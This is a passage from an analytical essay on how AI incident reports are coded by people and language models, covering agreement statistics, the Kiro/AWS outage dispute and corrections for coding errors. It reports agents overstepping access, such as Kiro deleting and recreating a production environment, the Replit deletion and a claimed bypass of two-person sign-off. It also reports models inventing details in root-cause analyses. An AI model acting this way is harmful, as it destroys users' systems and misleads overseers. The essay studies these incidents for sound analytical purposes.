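The models did better than the people on every code. The comparison may slightly overstate their advantage, because they were trained on the same office's codes and could learn its habits. The differences between the codes are more informative. A narrative nearly always names the injured part of the body, but to code the event, a coder has to decide how the injury happened and choose among hundreds of possibilities. Both people and models missed the original event code about half the time.

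Better models cannot remove all of this disagreement. When regional coding experts recoded 1,000 cases, pairs of them agreed only 70.4% of the time on average. Measure mentions the job title "firefighter/paramedic", which fits two codes in a scheme that allows only one.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics introduced the models gradually, according to its *Automated Coding of Injury and Illness Data*. It accepts a model's most likely code only if the model's confidence exceeds a threshold, and people code the rest. In a set of slides, the Bureau describes setting the threshold by trying several and comparing each resulting mixture of machine and human codes with a gold standard, a set of carefully checked codes. It also advises holding back a sample of cases to keep reassessing the models.

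For 2014, the models assigned only occupation codes, and only 26% of those. By 2019 they assigned about 85% of all codes, and Nextgov's *How the Bureau of Labor Statistics is Ditching Hand-coding Data* (2019) reported that the newest models made "significantly fewer errors" than people. The Bureau used the models less when the material changed. People coded every 2020 case that mentioned Covid, because the disease was new. A new edition of OIICS then reduced the share of codes assigned automatically from about 92% to 81% for 2023. The share for nature of injury fell from 95% to 72%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year*.

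The Bureau had more than 1.3 million coded cases by 2017, while the CSET and GMF teams had each coded only about 200 AI incidents by 2024. A language model can code reports from written instructions, without a training set, but hand-coded cases are still needed to test how well it does.

The other is a set of descriptive codes that match the Bureau's form. On the form, the employer describes what the worker was doing, what happened, what the injury was and what object caused it, and the codes record those answers. No code records why the hose came off the fryer. News articles don't follow a form, and they often leave out the causes that analysts of AI incidents most want to code.

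### Inside the MIT tracker and the OECD monitor

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to code the AI Incident Database, and the MIT AI Risk Repository puts its coverage at 1,600 incidents. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes the original process:

1. The tool sends all the reports on an incident to a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The model writes a summary, lists the reported harms, and assigns the domain, subdomain and causal codes.
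2. In a separate request, the model rates the severity of those harms in ten categories, such as physical harm and financial loss. It receives only the structured list of harms, because commentary in the articles had contributed to wrong ratings.
3. The tool stores the codes with a short justification for each, and a rating of whether the reports contained enough information to code the incident reliably.

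The tool also assigns each incident one of the EU AI Act's four risk levels, from minimal to unacceptable. Rating severity without the articles is a sensible precaution against dramatic writing skewing the ratings, but if the model misses a harm in step 1, it can't correct the omission in step 2.

Mylius's spot checks in 2025 suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, which is a large difference on a scale of 1 to 5. Differences were more common for qualitative categories of harm than for quantitative ones. A few ratings were much further off, and Mylius traced some of these to sparse or inconsistent reports. The stored justifications usually showed what had gone wrong.

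The OECD's monitor has to find incidents as well as code them, and it starts from about 1,000 AI-related news events a day. From summaries of these events, a small model discards those that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards, and a larger model sorts the rest. The models then classify each article from its text, and the event takes the most common label among its articles. Another model codes the event from three of the articles. The system then finds the ten most similar summaries already in the monitor, and a model decides whether any of them belongs with the new event.

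In the OECD's example of the majority rule, the models first label an event an incident. If the event has three articles and the models label two of them hazards, the event's label changes to hazard. If none of the articles is about an incident or hazard, the monitor drops the event.

Taking a majority vote across articles about the same incident helps when the model's errors on them are independent. If the model labels each article correctly 80% of the time, a majority of three will then be correct about 90% of the time. But if all three articles are rewrites of one agency story, they will probably get the same label, and the majority will be correct about as often as a single label. The AI Incident Database's five reports on the Replit deletion, for example, all relied heavily on Lemkin's posts.

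A vote also counts every article equally, however much its writer knew. Suppose two morning articles describe a dangerous fault and an evening article reports that the fault injured someone. The majority rule codes the event as a hazard, although the evening article contains the best evidence. The OECD's account of its method gives no figure for how often its models agree with human coders, so it is hard to tell how often such errors happen.

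### The MIT pilot of June 2026

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot that compared models with people on ten incidents. The team chose one incident from each of the seven risk domains and a second from each of the three most common. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research coded all ten independently. They followed the same instructions as the models and worked only from the raw reports. They then discussed their differences and settled on consensus labels.

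Eight models then coded the same incidents: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5; Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 3 Flash Preview; OpenAI's GPT-5.2; and Kimi K2.5. The tracker was using Sonnet 4 at the time.

The reviewers often disagreed with each other. Their quadratically weighted kappa was 0.31 for harm severity and 0.56 for the EU risk level. On severity, domain and the causal fields, several models agreed with the consensus at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. On subdomain, the models that fell short of the reviewers' agreement missed it by about one incident. On the EU risk level, Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B all had a kappa below zero, meaning they agreed with the consensus less than would be expected by chance.

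The team then had Opus 4.6 review the models' reasoning about risk levels, especially where ratings differed from the consensus, and propose five clarifications to the prompt. They tested each clarification alone, then all five together. With the combined prompt, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement on all five taxonomies. It was also the most consistent model, giving the same answer across three runs 94% of the time on average. Haiku 4.5 was the least consistent, at 69%.

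Ten incidents are too few to say much about how good a model is. Suppose a model matches the consensus on 8 of them. One standard method for calculating a 95% interval, the Wilson interval, is:

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share of matches, n is the number of incidents, and z is 1.96. With p = 0.8 and n = 10, the centre is 0.717 and the half-width is 0.227, so the interval runs from about 49% to 94%. The model could be anywhere from wrong half the time to nearly perfect. With 80 matches in 100 incidents, the interval would be 71% to 87%. The MIT team therefore treats differences of one or two incidents between models as noise. The 100 severity ratings don't make up for the small sample, because they come from the same ten incidents.

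The final result is weaker still because the revised prompts were tested on the same ten incidents. If six prompts each really got 60% of incidents right, with independent errors, the chance that at least one would score 8 or more out of 10 is about two in three, so picking the best one would make it look much better than it is. Real prompts for a single model tend to fail on the same incidents, which reduces this effect. But Opus 4.6 wrote the clarifications after seeing where the models had disagreed with the consensus on these incidents, so some improvement was to be expected even if the new prompt works no better elsewhere.

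The human baseline is also easier to reach than it seems, because the team compared the reviewers with each other but compared the models with the reviewers' consensus. Suppose two reviewers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, make independent errors, and always settle their differences on the right answer. They will agree with each other 68% of the time, but their consensus will be right 96% of the time. A model that is right only 70% of the time will match that consensus in 68% of cases, so it will appear to have reached the human level even though it is less accurate than either reviewer. A fairer test would compare the model with each reviewer separately.

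All eight models scored well above the reviewers' agreement on the causal fields, but this is weak evidence that they can identify causes. These are the MIT fields for entity, intent and timing, and the team scored them by simple matching, without correcting for chance agreement. Among the 988 incidents with MIT codes described earlier, answering "AI, unintentional, post-deployment" every time would match 75% of the codes.

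The MIT team plans a larger study and will set aside human-coded incidents for later checks, which should answer the objection about the prompts. For now, the pilot is stronger evidence that people find severity and risk level hard to code than that a model can code them well.

### Four larger tests

Four other studies used larger samples. Popchanovska and colleagues coded how organisations responded to incidents. De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, identified workplace incidents and the tasks the AI was performing. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, sorted security incidents and other AI harms into 20 risk categories. *The CASE Framework* assigned failures of AI agents to layers, such as the single agent or human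 oversight.

| What the models coded | Sample | Between people | With the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses to incidents | 300 records | Kappa 0.76 | Kappa 0.84 with one person, 0.88 with the other |
| Whether the incident happened at work | 100 incidents | Kappa 0.79 | Kappa 0.66, then 0.85 with a revised prompt |
| The task the AI was performing | 100 incidents | Kappa 0.89 | Kappa 0.76, then 0.97 with a revised prompt |
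| Category of security risk | 1,200 incidents | One reviewer only | The reviewer overrode 553 of the models' consensus labels |
| Layer of an agent's failure | 363 candidate incidents | Not tested | Kappa 0.83 between two prompts for one model, 0.64 between two models |

The study of responses has the best design of the four. Two people labelled each record without seeing the model's labels or each other's, and Popchanovska and colleagues compared the model with each of them separately. The model's labels were identical to one person's for 48% of records and to the other's for 55%, but the two people's labels were identical for only 27%. The people probably departed from an ordinary reading of the text in different places, while the model mostly followed it. The kappas fit this explanation quite well. If the two people's labels differed from the model's independently, their kappa with each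 other would be about 0.74, the product of their kappas with the model (0.84 and 0.88).

Agreement on some codes was much weaker than the averages. For "conflict of interest protections", kappa was 0.17 between the two people and 0.21 between the model and one of them. The people labelled lists of actions that a model had already extracted and never saw the articles, so the kappas don't measure extraction errors. In a separate check of 375 extracted statements, another model judged 86.7% to be faithful to the source. Most of the faulty ones had dropped a hedge or an attribution. Such omissions may not matter much in a list of responses, but they would be serious when coding causes, because "the company believes an update was responsible" would become "an update was responsible".

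The rise in kappa from 0.76 to 0.97 in the workplace study has the same weakness as the MIT pilot. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues found that the model had been picking plausible tasks from the wrong sector, so they told it to match the sector too, then tested the new prompt on the same 100 incidents. The instruction may well help with other incidents. But the new kappa is higher than the 0.89 between the two researchers, and they would have to code another 100 incidents to learn how much of the gain applies to new ones. The researchers had also judged the model's proposed tasks instead of choosing their own, which tends to raise agreement.

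Lambros and Wilson had three models vote on each incident. A single reviewer, also an author of the study, then labelled 1,200 incidents from their text alone, looked at the models' votes, and chose a final label. The reviewer's first label differed from the models' consensus about 75% of the time, and the final label differed in 553 cases, or 46%. So the reviewer switched to the models' answer in at least about 340 cases after seeing it. Some of these changes probably corrected real mistakes. Others may have been deference to the models, and with only one reviewer there is no way to separate the two.

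The models were much more accurate on some categories than others. When they assigned an incident to prompt injection (malicious instructions in a model's input), they were right 93% of the time, compared with 13% for weaknesses in vector stores and embeddings (the numerical representations many AI systems use to search documents). The classifier behind the published counts never labeled an incident "out of scope", although about 38% of the reviewed incidents belonged in none of the 20 categories. A model that always picks a category will inflate some of the counts, even if it classifies the incidents that do fit correctly.

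The kappa of 0.83 in *The CASE Framework* came from one model, Claude Opus 4.8, given two wordings of the same instructions. The paper acknowledges that this shows the wording made little difference. When GPT-5.6 coded the same 363 candidates, kappa fell to 0.64. Most disagreements were about whether a case involved an AI agent. After the first author settled the disagreements, the collection grew from 50 incidents to 62, so relying on one model would have left out nearly a fifth of the final collection.

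The two models agreed much less on the codes for additional causes. Their lists of secondary layers overlapped by only 17%, counting shared codes as a fraction of all codes either model assigned. The CIRAS coders scored at least 78% on essentially the same measure. The paper's main finding, that 82% of agent failures involve more than one layer, depends on these secondary codes, so it should carry far less weight than a kappa of 0.83 would justify.

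### Easy and hard codes in medical reports

In *Improving medication error classification using a reasoning large language model*, Krifors, Beskow and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's o4-mini on 200 incident reports from a Swedish region. In 192 reports (96%), the model agreed with two expert pharmacists on whether the incident involved medication. On the harder question of which stage of the medication process had failed, such as prescription, dispensing or administration, it agreed with them in 153 (76.5%).

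The harder question has eight possible answers instead of two, and the stages are hard to tell apart. A nurse who gives the wrong dose may have misread a correct prescription or followed a wrong one, and the report may not make clear which. Some of the mistakes on the easier question were simple misreadings, such as taking the name of a sales catalogue for a drug. The 96% may also overstate how well the model did. Medication errors make up only 5% to 6% of incidents in the region, so in a random sample a model that always answered "no" would score about 94%. The study reports no kappa that would correct for this kind of chance agreement.

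The Swedish team had 75,000 old reports, which more than 500 people had classified in their own ways. When the team gave the model examples of these classifications, the model agreed with the manual codes only about half the time. Explicit rules raised this to about 75%. The team made further progress by writing down what experienced pharmacists knew but had never documented, and by adding a second prompt that criticised each answer. A large stock of coded cases, like the Bureau's, is therefore an advantage only if the coders followed the same rules.

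In the final system, the model classifies each report three times and critiques each classification, which gives six answers. If they split 6–0 or 5–1, the system accepts the majority. Krifors and colleagues suggest sending 4–2 and 3–3 splits to a person. This resembles the Bureau's confidence threshold and is an easy way to find ambiguous reports, but it doesn't catch errors that the model makes every time.

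Facts that a report states outright are even easier to code. In *A Large Language Model-Based Approach for Coding Information from Free-Text*, Rango, Lorenzoni and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to code reports of falls in Italian hospitals. At the best settings, the model was right about 95% of the time on whether a patient had fallen in the bedroom and 98% of the time on whether the fall had caused an injury. But the researchers included only records that gave the location or mentioned whether there was an injury, which left out those where a model might guess. They warn against assuming similar results for the severity of an injury or how it happened. In one record the model got wrong, staff had found the patient near the bed, but the text also mentioned the bathroom. A person could infer that the fall happened in the bedroom, but the model apparently relied on the word "bathroom".

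Across these studies and the Bureau's, agreement is highest when the answer is explicit in the text and falls as the coder has to infer more. Identifying a cause usually takes more inference than assigning any of these codes.

### Why agreement does not show that a cause is correct

Popchanovska and colleagues state that their agreement figures do not show that every label is correct. The MIT AI Risk Initiative is less careful. It concludes that its method has "comparable accuracy to the human baseline", but the pilot measured agreement with two reviewers who often disagreed with each other.

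If two clinicians and a model all code the location of a fall as "bathroom", the patient almost certainly fell there, because the nurse who wrote the report knew where the patient was. But the writer of an article about an AI failure often doesn't know the cause. Suppose that 60 of 100 reports give the true cause and 40 give a wrong one, and that a person and a model each code what the report states 95% of the time. They will agree on about 90 incidents, but each will have the right cause for fewer than 60.

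For example, a person and a model given only the White House's statement about the visa forms might both choose a code for deception. They would agree, but both would lack the information that the practice form had failed to load.

People and models may also share biases unrelated to the report. Language models learn from human writing, including many accident accounts that give the operator's mistake as the only cause. When a report doesn't make the cause clear, both may therefore favor "agent's error" over "missing control". Adding a model from another company is unlikely to help much, because it has probably learned from similar text.

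The workplace study is the only one of these that used a language model to decide directly what caused an incident. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues surveyed workers about the traits they wanted in an AI system, using twelve pairs of opposites such as practical and imaginative. For each incident, GPT-5 judged from the news coverage whether the system had shown the wrong trait, and whether the incident would still have occurred with the opposite one. The researchers counted the mismatch as a cause if GPT-5 judged that the opposite trait would have prevented the incident and workers preferred that trait. They conclude that such mismatches caused 179 of 214 workplace incidents, or 84%.

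It is reasonable to define a cause as something without which the incident wouldn't have happened, but nobody can tell from a news article whether that was the case. When a lawyer files invented citations, a more practical system might have prevented it, but so might a colleague who checked the references, and no article reports what would have happened in either case. Two researchers reviewed the model's answers for 100 incidents and largely accepted them, with a kappa of 0.87 between the researchers and 0.90 with the model. However, they were shown each answer and asked only whether it was plausible, and they had no more evidence than the model did.

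The method also gives the model twelve chances to find a cause in each incident, because one qualifying pair of traits is enough. If the model wrongly accepted each pair 5% of the time, independently, it would report such a cause in 46% of the incidents that had none. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues note that their definition doesn't rule out other contributing factors, so the 84% is best read as the share of incidents to which a mismatch plausibly contributed.

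A better test of causal coding would use incidents that somebody investigated later. The model and the human coders would receive only the early reports, and the analyst would compare their codes with the investigation's findings. For the breach of Hugging Face, both would get OpenAI's first disclosure, and the analyst would use the later accounts to identify the causes they had missed. The analyst should score the people as strictly as the model, because the causes they assign may be no more accurate.

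## Handling sparse and contradictory reports

Early reports are often the only ones a coder will ever get, and they can be defective in four ways.

When a report doesn't mention an agent's permissions, a coder may assume the usual cause, which inflates the counts for common codes, or may take the omission to mean "no", which lowers the counts for whatever journalists rarely mention. Computer programs that assign causes of death from interviews with relatives make a similar error. *VA-Calibration* (Pramanik, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a "pull" towards certain causes when such a program fails to recognise the right one.

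A report may describe a fact vaguely. For example, "The agent had broad access" fits several codes, so even careful coders will choose different ones, which makes the counts noisy.

Accounts may conflict. The code then depends on which account the coder trusted, and the finished record doesn't show that anyone made a choice.

Many articles may rely on the same source. A coder who sees the same claim in ten articles will tend to mark it as well supported, even though only one person may have made it.

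### The Kiro outage

All four defects affect the coverage of an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, published in February 2026, relied on four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make certain changes in mid-December, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A system customers use to explore their costs was down for 13 hours. Amazon replied in a public statement that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI.

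The table sets the two accounts side by side. Amazon's column also includes what the company told the newspaper.

| Question | Financial Times | Amazon | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What failed? | One system, for 13 hours | Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions | Interruption of one service: present. Duration: press only |
| Did the agent act? | Yes, it deleted and recreated the environment | Calls the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, does not describe the change | Agent acted: present. Deletion: press only |
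| Was its access too broad? | AI tools got the same permissions as their operator | The engineer had broader permissions than expected | Excessive access: present, inferred |
| Did a second person have to approve? | No, though this would be normal | Made peer review mandatory afterwards | Missing approval: present |
| Did Kiro ask the engineer first? | Not stated | It does so by default | Unknown |
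| Was it the agent's error? | Yes, by implication | No | Disputed |

The two accounts conflict mostly on the last row. They are compatible on the access and the missing approval, which are the conditions an engineer could change. A coder who records conditions can therefore capture nearly everything useful without deciding which account is right. The coder does have to decide if the codebook requires a main cause, human or AI, as MIT's entity field does.

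Amazon argues that the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action. That is true of the misconfigured role, but it doesn't show that an engineer with the same role would have deleted the environment. "Disputed" should be a separate value from "unknown", and the record should include both positions, who holds them and what interests they have. Here, Amazon sells Kiro to customers, and the newspaper's sources are unnamed. A company can also change its stated cause before anyone outside sees it. Fortune (2026) describes a later series of Amazon incidents for which an internal document first cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor. According to CNBC, someone removed the reference before a meeting. Amazon says that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it.

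The newspaper also reported a second outage. In its statement, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The second outage needs its own record, with only its location marked as disputed.

The AI Incident Database's entry *Kiro AI Coding Tool Was Reportedly Implicated in 13-Hour AWS Cost Explorer* (2026) keeps both accounts and marks the date as approximate. At first the entry had only one report, an article in The Verge that relayed the Financial Times. It later listed five, but that doesn't mean five people saw what the agent did. A Reuters story in The Standard is independent evidence of Amazon's position, because Reuters got its own reply from Amazon, but it took its account of Kiro's actions from the Financial Times.

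Retellings also introduce errors. The Reuters story puts both outages in December, but the Financial Times dated only one. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), which a model wrote, refers to "unauthorized changes", although the Financial Times's sources said that engineers had allowed them. It also blames a malfunction of the AI system, although the cause is disputed. Wang, Zhu and colleagues, in their study of 695 agent incidents, write that Kiro bypassed the required two-person sign-off, but the newspaper had reported that the engineers did not require one. The word "bypassed" would change the code from a missing control to a control that the agent defeated, and a developer would fix those two problems differently.

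### Four models and 19 radiotherapy incidents

*Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology* (Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing causal codes against later investigations, using 19 published incidents from an American radiotherapy reporting system. The researchers gave four models the opening section of each report, which describes the background and what happened, and asked for a root cause analysis.

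The models did not see the rest of the report, where a national expert panel set out the causes, contributing factors, lessons and recommended actions. Five medical physicists then judged the output. Two of them assessed each case independently, without knowing which model had written what.

In the table, precision is the share of a model's points that matched a cause in the panel's report, and recall is roughly the share of the panel's causes that the model found. The physicists also judged whether each point was correct, even if the panel had not listed it.

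| Model | Precision | Recall | Judged correct | Outputs with invented content | Overall rating (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 11% | 4.82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 32% | 4.26 |
| Grok 3 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 29% | 4.26 |
| o3 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 61% | 3.76 |

The physicists accepted many causes that the panel had not listed. Some may be real, because the panel's lists were not exhaustive. But the physicists had not investigated the incidents either, so "correct" here means little more than "plausible".

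Their ratings were also lenient about invented details. GPT-4o invented something in about a third of its outputs and still averaged 4.26 out of 5. Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues describe the inventions as generally minor, mostly explanatory details that the narrative did not support. Such details may be tolerable in a draft that a physicist will check, but they are a serious fault in a database of causes, because a coder would turn them into codes.

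All four models are now old, and newer ones may well do better. But the test was easier than coding raw reports, because the published cases are cleaner. Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues warn that the narratives may also contain implicit clues to the cause. They ran each model only once per case, so the test doesn't show how much the answers would vary between runs.

In one case, one of four models abstained from naming a root cause. Its answer failed every measure, but the experts agreed with it on review because the incident was a routine alert with no harm and no workflow failure. The other three models all named causes. A scoring rule that treats every abstention as a failure would favour those three.

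### Checks on a single code

Deleting the sentence that states the cause and coding the report again tests whether a code depends on the report or on the coder's expectations. If the sentence about the overly broad token is deleted from an article on the PocketOS deletion, the code for excessive access should change to "unknown". If it doesn't, either another passage supports the code or the model doing the coding has added the cause itself, perhaps because its training data included coverage of PocketOS. Changing the names and dates makes such recall less likely. A harder test replaces the stated cause with a different one, such as an out-of-date file, and checks whether the code changes to match. With human coders, the shortened report has to go to someone who hasn't read the original.

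The test is most useful on a batch of reports. Suppose the model still assigns a code in 15 of 50 reports after the supporting passage is deleted, and no other passage in those 15 supports it. The model then probably assigns this cause without evidence in about 30% of similar reports that don't state a cause.

An easier check uses the word-for-word quotation attached to each code. A program can confirm that the quotation appears in the source, which catches invented evidence, but a person still has to judge whether the quotation supports the code. Amazon did say "User error, not AI error", for example, which is good evidence of its position but weak evidence of the cause. The record should therefore also name the speaker.

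Coders and models should also be allowed to leave the cause unassigned. In *From Narratives to Numbers*, Fan, Visokay and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 assign causes of death to 6,763 narratives from relatives. It labelled 1,503 of them "unclassified", and the researchers read those and found nothing that pointed to a cause. The most common narrative among them recorded only that the interviewee had thanked the interviewer. A program that always names a cause would sometimes be right about these narratives too, by guessing the most common cause of death.

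Abstention makes a model look better the more often it happens, so accuracy means little without the share of incidents coded. Suppose people have established the right code for 200 incidents, and the analyst sorts the model's answers by its confidence:

| Incidents the model codes | Share coded | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 100% | 140 | 70% |
| The 150 it is most confident about | 75% | 120 | 80% |
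| The 100 it is most confident about | 50% | 90 | 90% |
| The 50 it is most confident about | 25% | 48 | 96% |

An analyst can choose a confidence cut-off by plotting accuracy against the share of incidents the model codes. Here only 20 of the 50 least confident answers are right, so the analyst might well send those incidents to a person. A flat curve would mean that the model's confidence doesn't help separate right codes from wrong ones. The analyst should test the cut-off on incidents that weren't used to choose it, and shouldn't treat the incidents the model codes as typical, because they are mostly the well-reported ones.

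Repeating the run shows which codes are unstable. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, treat a single run as one draw from a distribution and recommend reporting the spread over many runs. Rewording the prompt serves a similar purpose. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) applied 64 prompts to each text and found that, for several models, the labels varied most across prompts on texts that people also found hard. Incidents with unstable codes are therefore good candidates for a human coder. But Timoneda and Vallejo Vera point out that a perfectly stable measure can be wrong every time. Comparing the codes with those from another company's model may expose some of these errors, but not the ones both models share.

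When an incident has several reports, it is best to code each source separately and then merge the codes. The coder first traces every article to its origin and codes only the sources that add new information. For Kiro, those are the Financial Times and Amazon. If the sources agree, the coder keeps the code. If only one covers the point, the coder keeps its code and notes that it has a single source. If they conflict, the coder marks the point as "disputed". With a majority vote like the OECD monitor's, five articles that relayed the Financial Times's account would count for more than Amazon's own account.

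### When the choice of model decides the conclusion

A collection can pass these checks fairly well and still produce a false comparison. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) reanalysed a study of economic news on Russian state television, in which human coders had recorded whether each item attributed the news to Russian officials. This is close to coding a cause, since the coder has to decide whom a text credits or blames. The study found that officials appeared more often with good news than with bad. Yang and Wang had eight models repeat the coding and left the rest of the analysis unchanged. With the coding from two of the models, officials instead appeared more often with bad news.

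A more accurate coder can produce a more biased estimate if its errors are concentrated in one group. Yang and Wang simulated a drug trial in which three coders looked for side effects in patients' notes. The true effect of the drug was 1.0. A coder who was right 85% of the time and made random errors produced an estimate of 0.62. The other two were right about 94% of the time, but one missed more side effects among treated patients, which gave an estimate of 0.37, and the other missed more among untreated patients, which gave 1.43. A comparison of coding agents with chatbots could be biased in the same way if a model overlooks a cause more often in reports about one of them.

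Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how common such errors are. They repeated 37 coding tasks from published social science with 18 models and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the results. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and small models did so for half. In most of these errors, the analysis missed a real effect.

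The choice of prompt explained less than 1% of the variation in risk, but someone who wants a particular answer could still choose a model and prompt that produce it. Baumann and colleagues could have reversed 68% of the true differences, and still reported statistical significance, by choosing among their models and a handful of rephrased prompts. Their models date from 2025 or earlier, but Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found in November 2026 that such choices can still flip the sign of a result.

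An analyst should choose the model and prompt before seeing any results, repeat the main comparison with other models, and publish every version of the comparison. If the finding changes direction from one version to another, the collection of reports doesn't support it.

### Correcting a count for coding errors

An analyst who knows how often a coder errs can correct the total for a cause with a simple formula. The formula uses the coder's *sensitivity*, the share of incidents with the cause that the coder flags, and *specificity*, the share of incidents without it that the coder leaves unflagged.

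true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a model flags a cause in 12% of incidents, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The true share is (0.12 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.70, or about 3%. Among 1,000 incidents, about 29 have the cause, and the model flags 23 of them. It also wrongly flags 97 of the other 971, so about four out of five flags are wrong even with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. These errors also make trends harder to detect, because if the true share doubled, the flagged share would rise only from 12% to 14%.

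Pramanik and colleagues apply the same idea to a list of several causes, using a table of error rates that shows how likely each cause is to be assigned, given the true cause. They warn that enlarging a collection without correcting it only makes the wrong figure more precise.

The result depends heavily on the error rates, so these have to come from a random, hand-coded sample of the same collection. A sample of only well-reported incidents would make the model look too accurate, because those are easier to code. If its specificity on them were 98%, the formula would give a true share of 13% instead of 3%. Checking only the flagged incidents would miss the causes the model failed to flag. Error rates from another collection may not apply. Pramanik and colleagues found that they differ between countries, and Fan and colleagues caution against assuming that accuracy at one site will hold at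 the next.

The sample must also be large. If the model correctly leaves 90 of 100 incidents unflagged, the 95% interval for its specificity runs from about 83% to 94.5%. Even if the sensitivity were known exactly, the true share could then be anywhere from zero to nearly 9%.

### Combining hand codes with model codes

*Prediction-powered inference* skips the error rates and measures the model's bias directly. For a share, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this form:

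estimate = model's share in the collection − (model's share in the sample − people's share in the sample)

Suppose a model codes 10,000 incidents and flags 12% of them as having a particular cause. People code a random 200 of these incidents and find the cause in six, or 3%. The model flagged 24 of the same 200, or 12%, including five of those six. Its bias in the sample is therefore 12% − 3%, or 9 percentage points. Subtracting this from the model's 12% for all 10,000 incidents gives an estimate of 3%.

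In this example, using the model makes the estimate worse. The 95% margin of error is about 4.3 points, compared with 2.4 for the 200 hand codes alone, because the model's many false flags add more noise than its 10,000 codes remove. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that gives the model's codes less weight when they are poor. With the best weight, about 0.2 here, the margin is 2.2 points, only slightly better than using no model. A model with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would be worth using, because it would make the 200 hand codes about as informative as 550. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for calculating how many hand codes a study needs.

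Coders can also stop once the estimate is precise enough, provided the statistical method allows for repeated looks at the data. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested this on misinformation in news headlines, using three inexpensive models released in 2026. Its method needed 616 human labels for an interval 10 points wide, 17% fewer than the best alternative.

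*Design-based supervised learning* applies a similar correction to comparisons and regressions, as *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) explains. People still have to choose the hand-coded incidents at random, but some incidents can have a higher chance of selection than others, as long as the analyst knows each incident's chance and weights the results to account for it. This is useful for rare causes. In the example above, people could code 100 of the 1,200 flagged incidents and 100 of the 8,800 others. Each coded incident would then represent 12 incidents in the flagged group or 88 in the other group, and the margin of error would fall to about 1.7 points for the same amount of work.

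Baumann and colleagues found that these corrections reduce false discoveries to the intended rate but can raise the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points, because the corrected margins of error are wider. Using 100 human labels without a model gave some of the best protection against false discoveries. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recover much of the lost precision by combining several open-weight models before applying the correction. For a small collection, it may be simpler to code a random sample by hand without a model.

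### Facts that no source contains

These corrections bring a model closer to what people would have coded from the same reports. If the reports omit a cause or get it wrong, the hand codes will too. In research on deaths, Pramanik and colleagues avoid this problem by taking their error rates from cases in which doctors had also examined tissue samples, so the reference cause of death doesn't depend on what relatives remembered. Relatives' accounts often aren't enough to identify the cause. In *LAVA* (2025), language models using these accounts named the right cause in only 48% to 54% of cases.

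No method can recover a fact that is absent from every source. Repeated runs and additional models only produce more guesses, and a guess that stays the same across runs is based on no more evidence than one that changes. Some facts may be permanently lost. Sidhu and colleagues note that a company deploying an AI system may be unable to monitor everything its users put into it.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe the agent's task in the Kiro outage as fixing a bug, but no public source gives the engineer's exact instructions or establishes whether the agent requested permission before deleting the environment. The Financial Times reports that Amazon posted an internal postmortem, which may answer both questions. Until Amazon publishes it, both codes should stay "unknown".

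## Testing a coded cause with logs and replays

A cause code based on a narrative is a hypothesis that the incident would have been less likely, or less harmful, without some condition. Investigators can't test this directly after most accidents. They can't repeat an icy takeoff with a more assertive first officer, for example. With an AI agent, they can often rerun the same situation and change one condition. If Amazon kept the engineer's instructions and a copy of the environment, it could do more than publish its postmortem. It could put Kiro in the same position a hundred times, word the instructions differently in half of the runs, and compare how often the agent deletes everything.

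### Finding the decisive step in a log

The execution log is a good place to look for conditions worth changing, but most long logs contain several mistakes, and agents recover from many of them. In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) annotated 170 logs of failed runs, from retail customer service to the diagnosis of cloud outages. They define the *critical failure step* as the first failure the agent does not recover from.

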